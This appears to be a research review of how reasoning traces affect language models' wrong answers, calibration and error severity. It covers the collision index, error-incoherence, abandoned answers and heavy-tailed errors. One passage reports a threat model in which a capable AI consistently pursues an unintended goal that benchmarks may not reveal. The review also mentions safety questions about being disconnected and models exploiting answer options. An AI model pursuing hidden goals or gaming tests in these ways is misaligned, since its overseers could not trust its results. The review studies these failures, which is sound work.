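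Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made high agreement a better sign that its answer was correct. It reached 80% agreement in 59% of cases with or without steps, but the majority was wrong in 28% of those cases with steps, compared with 39% without. Wrong answers with high agreement therefore fell from about 23% of all cases to about 17%. The size of this effect is uncertain because the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding did not test models trained to reason.

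### The collision index

Althoubi looks only at the wrong answers and asks how often two of them are the same. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a question, and *n*ₐ of them are the particular answer *a*, the collision index is

C = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. Take the problem about the cafeteria's apples, whose right answer is 9, and suppose that eight runs give 9 three times, 27 three times, and 49 and 3 once each. Five answers are wrong, so the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20. The answer 27 contributes 3 × 2 = 6, and the two single answers contribute nothing. The index is 6/20, or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five wrong answers were 27, and 0 if they were all different.

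The index is easy to misread because its formula leaves out right answers. Suppose reasoning corrects the runs that gave 49 and 3, and changes nothing else. The three remaining wrong answers are all 27, so the index rises from 0.3 to 1, although the model gives 27 as often as before. The chance that two answers picked at random from the eight are both wrong and identical stays at 11%. A higher index can mean that reasoning leads more runs to the same wrong answer, or that it removes scattered errors and leaves the repeated ones.

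### Ten comparisons with the same weights

Althoubi calculated the index from eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with thinking on and off. Three of the benchmarks contain maths problems without answer options (AMC, like AIME, is a maths competition). The whole experiment also covered two reasoning models from the Olmo family and two ordinary Gemma models, and produced 74,944 samples.

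| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. Both model sizes faced the same problems, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

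A more serious difficulty is that the two modes get different problems wrong. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with thinking off but to only 25 with it on, and those 25 may be problems with one especially attractive wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The tenth comparison, AMC at 32B, had only seven such problems, too few to use. The index rose in all nine others, with a median increase of 0.124. The increase hardly changed, so the difference in problems explains little of it.

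Althoubi also counted the distinct answers that each mode produced. On MATH-500, the count for the 8B model fell from 522 with thinking off to 339 with it on. This drop is not strong evidence that wrong answers became more concentrated, because a model that makes fewer errors would produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors were as scattered as before. Only about 170 of the 4,000 samples were wrong or missing with thinking on, compared with about 620 with it off, so the 339 distinct answers must include right ones.

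### Other explanations for the increase

The same-weights design rules out differences in size and training data, which matters given what Tan and colleagues found about larger models. Althoubi argues that it also rules out a preference for certain option positions, because that preference comes from the weights and the prompt, which stay the same. This is a little too strong, since the preference could have more influence in one mode than in the other. However, the Qwen3 judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested were less sensitive to order with thinking on, and the maths problems have no options.

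The multiple-choice results are the most precise but the hardest to interpret. Of the nine comparisons on shared problems, only three have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and all three are multiple choice. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. It finds that reasoning models are especially good at using the options, and that the wrong option a model picks often does not reflect its actual mistake. If one run calculates 18 and another calculates 23, both may choose 20 from the options, and the index then counts two different mistakes as the same one. The comparisons without options avoid this, but each uses only 12 to 28 shared problems.

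The same-weights test also covers only one family of models, but comparisons between separate models give some further support. Althoubi predicted in advance that reasoning models would have an index above 0.45 on MATH-500 and that the others would fall below it. All eight models matched the prediction, counting each Qwen3 mode as a model. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings.

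Even in the baseline, with thinking off, the Qwen3 models wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem on average, compared with about 6,300 with thinking on. The experiment therefore compares short traces with long ones, and moving from no trace to a short one may have a different effect. For instance, GPT-3's wrong answers on the trap puzzles of Hagendorff and colleagues became less alike when it wrote out steps.

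These results don't show how large the errors are, because the collision index only measures how often wrong answers match. It counts 27 and 49 apples as two different wrong answers, regardless of how far each is from the correct number. When the index rises, wrong answers match more often, but they could be closer to the truth or further from it than before.

### Confidence in wrong answers

A repeated error would do less harm if it came with some sign of uncertainty, such as a low probability assigned to the chosen answer. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, recorded this probability for seven models on more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. The models answered with either a letter alone or at least three steps of reasoning followed by a letter. Reasoning raised the probability for every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

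Whether that is a problem depends on calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. With reasoning, this error grew for five of the seven models. It shrank for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy had also improved. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, the error grew for all seven, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

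This is probably because the trace usually contains an argument for an answer before the model writes the letter. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar increase in models that read images, and attributes it to traces converging on a conclusion. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since longer traces went with lower confidence. After such an argument, the letter's probability measures how well the letter follows from that one trace. Similarly, the GPT-4o judge's scores had a narrow spread after a single explanation.

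In Bahuguna's study, Qwen2.5-7B's uncertainty showed up as disagreement between reasoning traces and almost never in the probability of the final answer. The model answered each GPQA question 64 times, with reasoning. Even in runs that disagreed with its most common answer, the letter it wrote was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most likely option. Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability raised the predicted chance of a right answer with thinking off and lowered it with thinking on. The 32B model showed no such reversal.

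Developers can also ask a model how sure it is. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, where any confidence is misplaced, calibration error rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But where more effort made the models more accurate, as on GPQA, their calibration improved. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when judging how certain experts are about statements on climate and health.

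Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. This held even on trivia, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy. To find the cause, they edited one model's traces. Its calibration error on trivia was 0.042 with the full trace and 0.150 with no trace. When they cut the passages in which it explored alternatives or backtracked, leaving a direct argument for the answer, the error was 0.161.

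This experiment helps reconcile the findings. Fu and colleagues asked ordinary models for a few steps toward an answer, which resembles the straight argument that brought no improvement here. A trace that includes other possible answers gives a model some reason to state less confidence. Mei, Lacombe and their colleagues mostly studied the effect of additional reasoning in models that already reason, and Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue did not reliably help. Reasoning can make a model better calibrated overall, while further reasoning can still make it more confident in the errors it fails to correct.

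Stated confidence may not be mainly an estimate of accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating, then let them either submit the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". In four ordinary models and four reasoning models, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Mei and colleagues cite earlier research showing a similar tendency in people, who became more confident when given more time to think, even when their answers stayed the same.

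### The same wrong rule

Brunswik's contrast implies that analysis should produce more collisions than intuition. In his experiment, several students who calculated the size agreed on the wrong answer of 16 cm. In one of the bat-and-ball experiments that Sundh plotted, about 94% of the wrong answers were 10 cents, which gives a collision index of about 0.89. These are collisions between people, whereas Althoubi measured collisions between runs of one model.

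The engineer who put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula is a closer parallel, because the repeated errors would all be his own. But he wrote the formula only once, while Qwen3 writes a new trace on every run. When its wrong answers agree, it is as if he had written the formula from scratch several times and put the extra minus sign in the same place each time. Carelessness would seldom produce that, but a lasting misunderstanding would, and so would a question whose wording invites one particular mistake.

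If a model misunderstands a rule, the misunderstanding should also affect its answers to other questions that call for that rule. The collision index can't show this because it treats each question separately. Puduppully and colleagues' computer-generated maths problems would allow a better test, since a program could check whether a model makes the same substitution in related problems.

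## Whether longer reasoning makes failures more random

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasons, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance instead of bias. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning makes wrong answers agree, which would lead us to expect reasoning models to fail systematically. Both findings can be true because they come from different comparisons, and the share of variance can rise even when every wrong answer is the same.

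### Bias and variance for multiple-choice answers

Hägele and colleagues split multiple-choice errors into bias and variance by turning each answer into a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. One version of their measure uses the Brier score, the squared distance between this list and the list for the right answer. The score is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, because the two lists then differ by 1 in two places.

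Suppose a model answering a four-option question directly picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. The variance is the remaining 0.72, so the error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2 = 0.60.

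For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. The result ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same answer to any question it gets wrong, to 1, when none of its error is systematic. Their main results use a version based on cross-entropy (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer), but they found similar trends with both.

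### Thirty answers per question

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all available by the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were split evenly among ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance there reflects both differences between repeated attempts and sensitivity to the examples.

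The researchers recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed for the software bugs. If the code passes a test in 70% of runs, the average error is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. The error-incoherence for that test is the variance divided by the average error, 0.21/0.3 = 0.7, which equals the pass rate.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's traces and found higher error-incoherence on the questions with longer traces in every setting. Error-incoherence was also higher on software tasks that took more actions. The rise was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

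The safety questions without answer options had no right answer, so the researchers couldn't measure bias. Instead, they converted the answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and found that the vectors were generally more spread out on questions with longer traces. This means the answers varied more, but it doesn't show that variation made up a larger share of the error.

### Do long traces only mark hard questions?

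The obvious objection is that models write more on harder questions. The researchers themselves found lower accuracy on questions with longer traces. In Althoubi's experiment, trace length strongly predicted whether an answer was right. On one benchmark, ranking answers by trace length put a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 96.5% of the time. People also make more careless mistakes on harder problems, so critics thought the main result was close to obvious.

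Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting a model's answers to each GPQA question at the median trace length, so that the shorter and longer halves contained the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

For example, suppose that with short traces, a model always gets one question right and always gives the same wrong answer to another. With long traces, it gets each question right half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5. The model's answers are less repeatable with long traces, but it sometimes gets right the question it always got wrong with short ones.

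The split still doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the extra variance. Critics pointed out that a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions, and any model answering them might show it. Something early in a run, such as two calculations that give different results, could also both lengthen the trace and leave the answer uncertain.

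*Value Leakage* (2026), on how a model's own values affect its answers, describes a similar problem. In most models, estimates were less biased when the traces were longer. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, and those runs ended up less biased. The first estimate could explain both the length and the lower bias. Changing the reasoning effort setting avoids this problem because the experimenter decides how much the model reasons.

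When Hägele and colleagues increased the reasoning budget, the models became more accurate on GPQA, and error-incoherence fell slightly, rather than rising, for all of them except Sonnet 4. In the models where it fell, variance must therefore have fallen by a larger proportion than bias, as it would if the extra budget mostly removed erratic mistakes and left the ones a model makes every time. This drop was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and long traces.

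They suggest that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct errors. They looked for signs of this by counting how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces, relative to their length. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, questions with more "Waits" had higher error-incoherence, whereas we would expect it to be lower if backtracking made errors more consistent. The explanation therefore remains untested.

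These results support using an unusually long trace as a warning that another run may give a different answer, but they don't support limiting a model's reasoning to make its failures more consistent.

### A ratio that rises with accuracy

Critics also objected to the measure's original name, "incoherence". In everyday language, an incoherent person is confused or self-contradictory. By this measure, a program that answers A to every question is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never errs can be almost completely incoherent if its errors are random. The researchers later changed the name to "error-incoherence" and stressed that it describes the makeup of a model's errors, not their number.

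The new name doesn't remove a problem with the arithmetic. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the code that Hägele and colleagues had released:

| How the nine answers fell | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
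| Three on each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, above a model that chooses evenly among the options. This happens because the cross-entropy version gives nearly all the weight to the most common answer when it averages the answers. If that answer is right, the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. The model in the four-option example would score about 1 instead of 0.60, although it is wrong most of the time.

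This applies when a model answers with a single letter, as Qwen3 did. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini instead gave a probability for each option in their main results, and this should reduce the problem.

The flaw matters most for comparisons between small and large models. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but the same or higher on the hardest ones. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the hardest questions with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question differ. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. The larger models were more consistent, and greater accuracy alone could have produced the rise in error-incoherence.

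Graham and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for trace length, and the same explanation doesn't work well there. Models are less accurate on questions with long traces, so a measure that rises with accuracy should tend to fall on them. Wrong answer keys are a more plausible distortion. Hägele and colleagues assume the keys contain no mistakes. If the key to an easy question is wrong, a good model will contradict it every time, and the measure will count this as pure bias. Such cases could make up much of the error on easy questions and little of it on hard ones. But wrong keys can't easily explain the difference between short and long traces on the same question, because the key is the same for both.

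Some of the variance may not be error in the usual sense. In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable. Graham and colleagues argue that a model may give different answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options.

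To exclude both explanations, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or a clear right answer, and let 16 commercial models respond freely to each one 20 times. Another model then grouped the responses into incompatible positions. On average, the models took the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question, so contradictions were rare on these questions. But reasoning was turned off or set to low effort in every model that allowed it, so this experiment can't show what happens in long traces.

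### From benchmark errors to accidents

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue an unintended goal, which they associate with bias, or it might be a "hot mess" that undermines its own efforts, which they associate with variance. They concluded that failures on hard tasks are likely to be inconsistent, and that future accidents may therefore resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

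The experiments give only weak support for this. A model that always picks option B on a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry, and we can't infer anything about its goals from its consistency. A system with a harmful goal might also answer benchmark questions correctly, and then its goal would not appear in either term.

The most direct test used very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. Critics replied that a tiny model misses the lowest point because it lacks the ability to reach it, not because it has another goal.

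Bias can also arise when developers train a model toward the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues write that their tasks contained no meaningful error of this kind, so their results concern only goals that a model acquires despite correct training. They expect wrong-target error to dominate in capable models where it does occur.

In a revised summary from February 2026, Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. They keep the comparison with industrial accidents and still regard the link with trace length as their most robust finding. That link has held up better than their other claims as a description of which errors accompany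 long traces.

### Making a model continue

Experimenters can also force a model to produce a longer trace. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its thinking, the software replaced the marker with the word "Wait", so the model continued. The software did this several times on each problem.

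On a set of grade-school maths problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with traces of normal length (385 tokens on average) to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this rise and fall as common.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to growing variance. If a model's typical answer is slightly off target, spreading its answers out at first makes more of them hit the target, and later fewer. They therefore call the early gain an illusion. But they did not rule out the simpler explanation that the first few additional steps corrected mistakes.

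As evidence, they measured the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when the answer is certain and grows as more answers become possible. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 with normal traces to 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens. However, they sampled the answers after a given trace, so the entropy, like the spread of the GPT-4o judge's scores, doesn't measure how much separate runs differ.

The reported entropy is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy, which was still 78.3% at that length. Even if the entropy is in bits, the wrong answers would have to be spread evenly over more than a thousand values per problem. The measure probably counts different ways of writing the same answer as separate answers.

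Forced continuation also differs from ordinary long reasoning because the model would otherwise have stopped. Still, the results show that the direction of the effect depends on how the experimenter adds reasoning. A larger budget made answers more accurate and slightly less erratic, while repeatedly forcing the model to continue eventually made them worse.

### Right answers that models abandon

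Models can also reach a right answer and then change it without interference. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every step and added a sentence stating that the model had found the answer, which forced the model to give one. This showed when the model first had the right answer and whether it kept that answer.

| Model and benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right at some point, but wrong at the end |
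|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These figures probably overstate how often a model abandons a solution it has found, because some correct answers along the way are lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and the average Qwen3 trace had about 126 steps, with the model made to answer after each one. A model that guessed at random, independently, at only five of those steps would be right at least once 76% of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues also found more abandoned answers on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), whereas lucky guesses would produce the opposite pattern.

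Calculation mistakes, like those in the highway engineers' formulas, were rarely the cause. In the tests with images, another model compared the last correct point in each trace with its ending, and most often found faulty logic or a misreading of the image. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

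The researchers also tried ending each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the traces' length by about half, but average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping early also prevents a trace from changing a wrong answer to a right one.

A model might abandon the same answer on every run, so a failure that follows an abandoned answer is not necessarily random. As a check on their method, Caldarella and colleagues ran one model three times on the same maths problems with images. Although its answers changed within a trace, it tended to end up right or wrong on the same problems each time.

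### How errors can agree and still count as random

Suppose the model in the four-option example now reasons before it answers. It picks the right option 80% of the time and the same wrong option the other 20%. The average error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, the squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the variance is 0.32.

| | Direct answers | Reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong | 20% on each of three options | 20% on one option |
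| Average error | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that two wrong answers match (collision index) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With reasoning, the model makes a third as much error and its wrong answers always agree, yet a larger share of its error counts as variance. The only remaining randomness is in whether a particular run goes wrong.

For a single question with one-letter answers, the Brier version of the measure reduces to

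error-incoherence = 1 − *w*(1 + *C*)/2

where *w* is the share of answers that are wrong and *C* is the collision index. More agreement among wrong answers lowers error-incoherence, and fewer wrong answers raise it. If reasoning had moved all the wrong answers to one option without improving accuracy, error-incoherence would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.40. In the example it rises because the improvement in accuracy outweighs the increase in agreement.

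Differences in accuracy can't fully reconcile the two findings, because the longer and shorter halves of the GPQA answers were about equally accurate. The difference between the experiments matters more for those answers. Althoubi turned reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter traces from models that were already reasoning. Althoubi draws the same distinction between turning reasoning on and the forced traces of Ghosal and colleagues. Switching a model from direct answers to reasoning could make its wrong answers agree more, while its answers could still be least consistent when its traces are unusually long.

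The two measures also have different practical implications. In the example, all the wrong reasoned answers agree, but only one reasoned answer in five is wrong, so the most common of many answers would almost always be right. If the model were instead wrong 80% of the time and always chose the same wrong option, the collision index would still be 1, but error-incoherence would be only 0.20 and the most common answer would almost always be wrong.

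## Whether reasoning adds rare, large errors

Neither the collision index nor error-incoherence on multiple-choice questions measures how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Brunswik's claim that analysis makes rare, large errors depends on that distance, and it is the half of his contrast with the least direct evidence for language models. A direct test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, use questions where errors can vary in size, and collect enough answers to catch failures that happen once in a thousand runs. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these features.

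### What a score of right or wrong leaves out

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 practical calculations. Most of the team works for the company whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. One question asked how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27. DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45, which is $1.82 too low, and scored 0. A model that mistook 5% a year for 5% a month would answer about $120,000 and also score 0.

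The chatbots got 45% to 63% of the questions right. Herambourg and colleagues attribute 35% of the errors to rounding and 33% to calculation mistakes, so many of the failures were probably harmless in practice. But a calculation mistake can be any size, and the scores don't show how many answers were closer to $120,000 than to $53,890.

### Measuring how bad an error is

When answers are numbers, the simplest measure of severity is the distance from the correct one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 10 has an error of 2. They classed errors larger than 2 as catastrophic.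 Depending on the model, 30% to 63% of answers had catastrophic errors.

The median error was 1.86 powers of ten, the mean was 3.65 and the worst was 142. The mean size of the errors is almost twice the median size, but it would be only 1.18 times the median if the errors were normally distributed around zero. The errors therefore have a heavy tail even on a logarithmic scale, which compresses large errors. The questions allow very large errors because some of the true values are as small as 10⁻²⁹ or as large as 10⁹⁰.

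Each model answered each question about 350 times. With errors capped at five powers of ten, about 91% of a typical model's error variance was between questions, and 9% was between repeated answers to the same question. So the models mostly made their large errors on the same questions each time. The prompts asked for explicit reasoning, but Fortuna and Bertalanič had turned off the models' thinking modes. Their results show that models can make very large errors even when they write out short reasoning, but we can't tell whether direct answers would have been better or worse.

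Most answers aren't numbers, so a grader has to judge how serious their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and had every answer rated from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A rating of 0.5 or 1 means the answer is imprecise but its gist is right, 2.5 or 3 means the error would mislead a typical reader, and 3.5 or 4 means the model confidently invented something, such as a court ruling that doesn't exist. Two other language models graded each answer, and a third settled large disagreements.

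To summarize the tail, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

where *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with severity *m* or higher. The slope *b* measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. With a slope of 1, each additional point of severity makes them ten times rarer. With a slope of 0.5, it makes them only about three times rarer, which means a heavier tail.

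The main finding is that models with almost the same error rate can have different slopes. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each made an error on 58.6% of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. If the formula held exactly, errors of severity 3 or worse would be about 20 times rarer than errors of severity 1 or worse for DeepSeek, and about 175 times rarer for Ministral. With the scores that Wang describes as human consensus, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other and clearly different slopes. With the automated scores, 31 pairs did.

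The number of pairs is uncertain, ranging from 7 to 58 depending on how the two automated graders' scores were combined. Those graders agreed only modestly, with a reliability of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.55 for their average. Three people who rated a sample of 519 answers agreed more closely, with a reliability of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three.

The slope also depends on where the tail begins, and Wang let the software choose a starting point for each model. On the automated scores, it fitted DeepSeek-V3.2's slope to all 5,548 of its errors but Ministral's to only the 231 rated 2.5 or worse, so the two slopes describe different parts of the distribution. Changing the starting points also reverses the relationship between model size and tail weight. Among 14 models of the standard "dense" design, larger ones had heavier tails when each model had its own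 starting point (a rank correlation of −.56 between size and slope), but lighter tails when every model's slope covered all its errors (+.79).

Like high kurtosis, a heavy tail does not necessarily mean many severe errors. Across the 21 models, the slope was almost unrelated to the share of errors rated 3 or worse. Counting severe errors directly avoids this problem, and the counts differed significantly in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. The counts are better evidence than the slope that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, although they still depend on the graders' ratings.

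We can't determine the effect of a reasoning trace from any of this. Wang excluded three reasoning models because their traces exceeded the limit of 500 tokens per answer. One reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, stayed in and had the third-heaviest tail by the automated scores, but there was no version without reasoning to compare it with. Fortuna and Bertalanič also excluded a small version of DeepSeek-R1 because its traces were too long. Studies that measure severity can therefore leave out reasoning models, along with their unfinished answers, which are also failures.

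### Counting with and without a trace

The study closest to Brunswik's experiment uses a counting task. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid between 1 and 20 short records in a long passage of unrelated essays and asked models to count them. Each record gave a city's audit score. They compared thinking with non-thinking answers in 12 groups, ten of which used the same weights for both. Without thinking, the model could write at most 64 tokens and was supposed to give only the total, so its answers were much closer to direct answers than the 1,400-token ones in Althoubi's baseline.

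In the shortest passages, direct answers had a median accuracy of 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group.

Shan and colleagues proposed a different source of error for each mode. A direct count behaves like the true number *N* plus normal noise, rounded to a whole number, and the noise grows in proportion to *N*. If its standard deviation is σ for a single record, the chance of a correct answer is

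2Φ(1/(2*N*σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With thinking, the model lists the records one by one and has a small chance γ of failing at each step, plus a chance α of failing for reasons unrelated to the number of records. The chance of a correct answer is then

(1 − α)(1 − γ)ᴺ

These are close to Brunswik's two processes. In terms of the PNP model, λ is 1 for direct answers and small for reasoned ones.

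The formula for thinking fits well. When the researchers predicted the accuracy at each count from the other counts, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 15.2 points for direct answers. In the shortest passages, for example, a direct-answer accuracy of 30% with ten records implies noise of about 1.3 records. The formula then predicts 80% with three records and 15% with twenty, but the actual medians were 100% and 0%. Direct counts may be biased as well as noisy when there are many records, because a model that always undercounts would never be right.

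Shan and colleagues inferred both patterns from accuracy alone and did not analyze how far off the answers were. If a failed step means missing a record or counting it twice, it changes the total by only one. The noise in direct counting would grow from 1.3 at ten records to 2.6 at twenty. The trace should therefore make errors both rarer and smaller in this task, because the steps are added together. A failed step changes the result more when later steps multiply the error, as in the highway engineers' formulas.

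Qwen3-32B did worse with thinking in one extreme condition. When a single record was hidden in a passage of 100,000 tokens, the model found it in 22 of 30 passages without thinking but only 14 with thinking. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, the trace reached its limit of 4,096 tokens before the model gave an answer. Nine of those traces repeated the same phrases, and the other three kept listing things such as paragraph numbers or supposed records. A missing answer has no numerical size. It does little harm if a person or program notices it and tries again, but more if the answer was needed urgently.

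*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports error sizes for whole-number answers, but only with thinking on. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 miscounted the letters in 15 of 200 English words. The published average and standard deviation imply that no count was off by more than four.

A harder task was to find the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B got this right only 30% of the time, but its typical answer was one too low, and about nine in ten answers were between three too low and one too high. Brunswik attributed this pattern of frequent but small errors to intuition, yet it appeared here with thinking on. The short strings left little room for a plausible answer to be far off. Accuracy was about 33% with thinking off, but we don't have the error sizes for that setting, so we can't tell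 whether thinking changed the spread.

Larni and colleagues also ran Gemma4-31B in both modes and found almost identical accuracy on most tasks. They recorded zero thinking tokens for this model when thinking was on, so it may not have reasoned at all.

### Failures that appear only with thinking

Even when a trace makes a model more accurate overall, it may cause some failures that a direct answer would have avoided. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, looked for these by comparing the two modes on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions:

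| Outcome | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| Right only with thinking | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Right only without thinking | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| Wrong in both modes | 2.7% | 9.5% |

Thinking corrected far more answers than it made wrong, but the answers it made wrong accounted for 28% of Qwen's errors after thinking and 44% of Hunyuan's. Jayarao and colleagues found something similar when models judged answers to reasoning questions. Only the thinking judge was right in 16.6% of cases, only the non-thinking judge was right in 1.7%, and both were wrong in 1.9%. Nearly half of the thinking judge's errors were therefore on cases that the non-thinking judge got right.

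Some of these failures may be due to chance rather than thinking. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without thinking. If it answers once in each mode, it will be right without thinking and wrong with thinking 4.75% of the time. To show that the trace caused a failure, an experimenter would have to ask the same question repeatedly in both modes.

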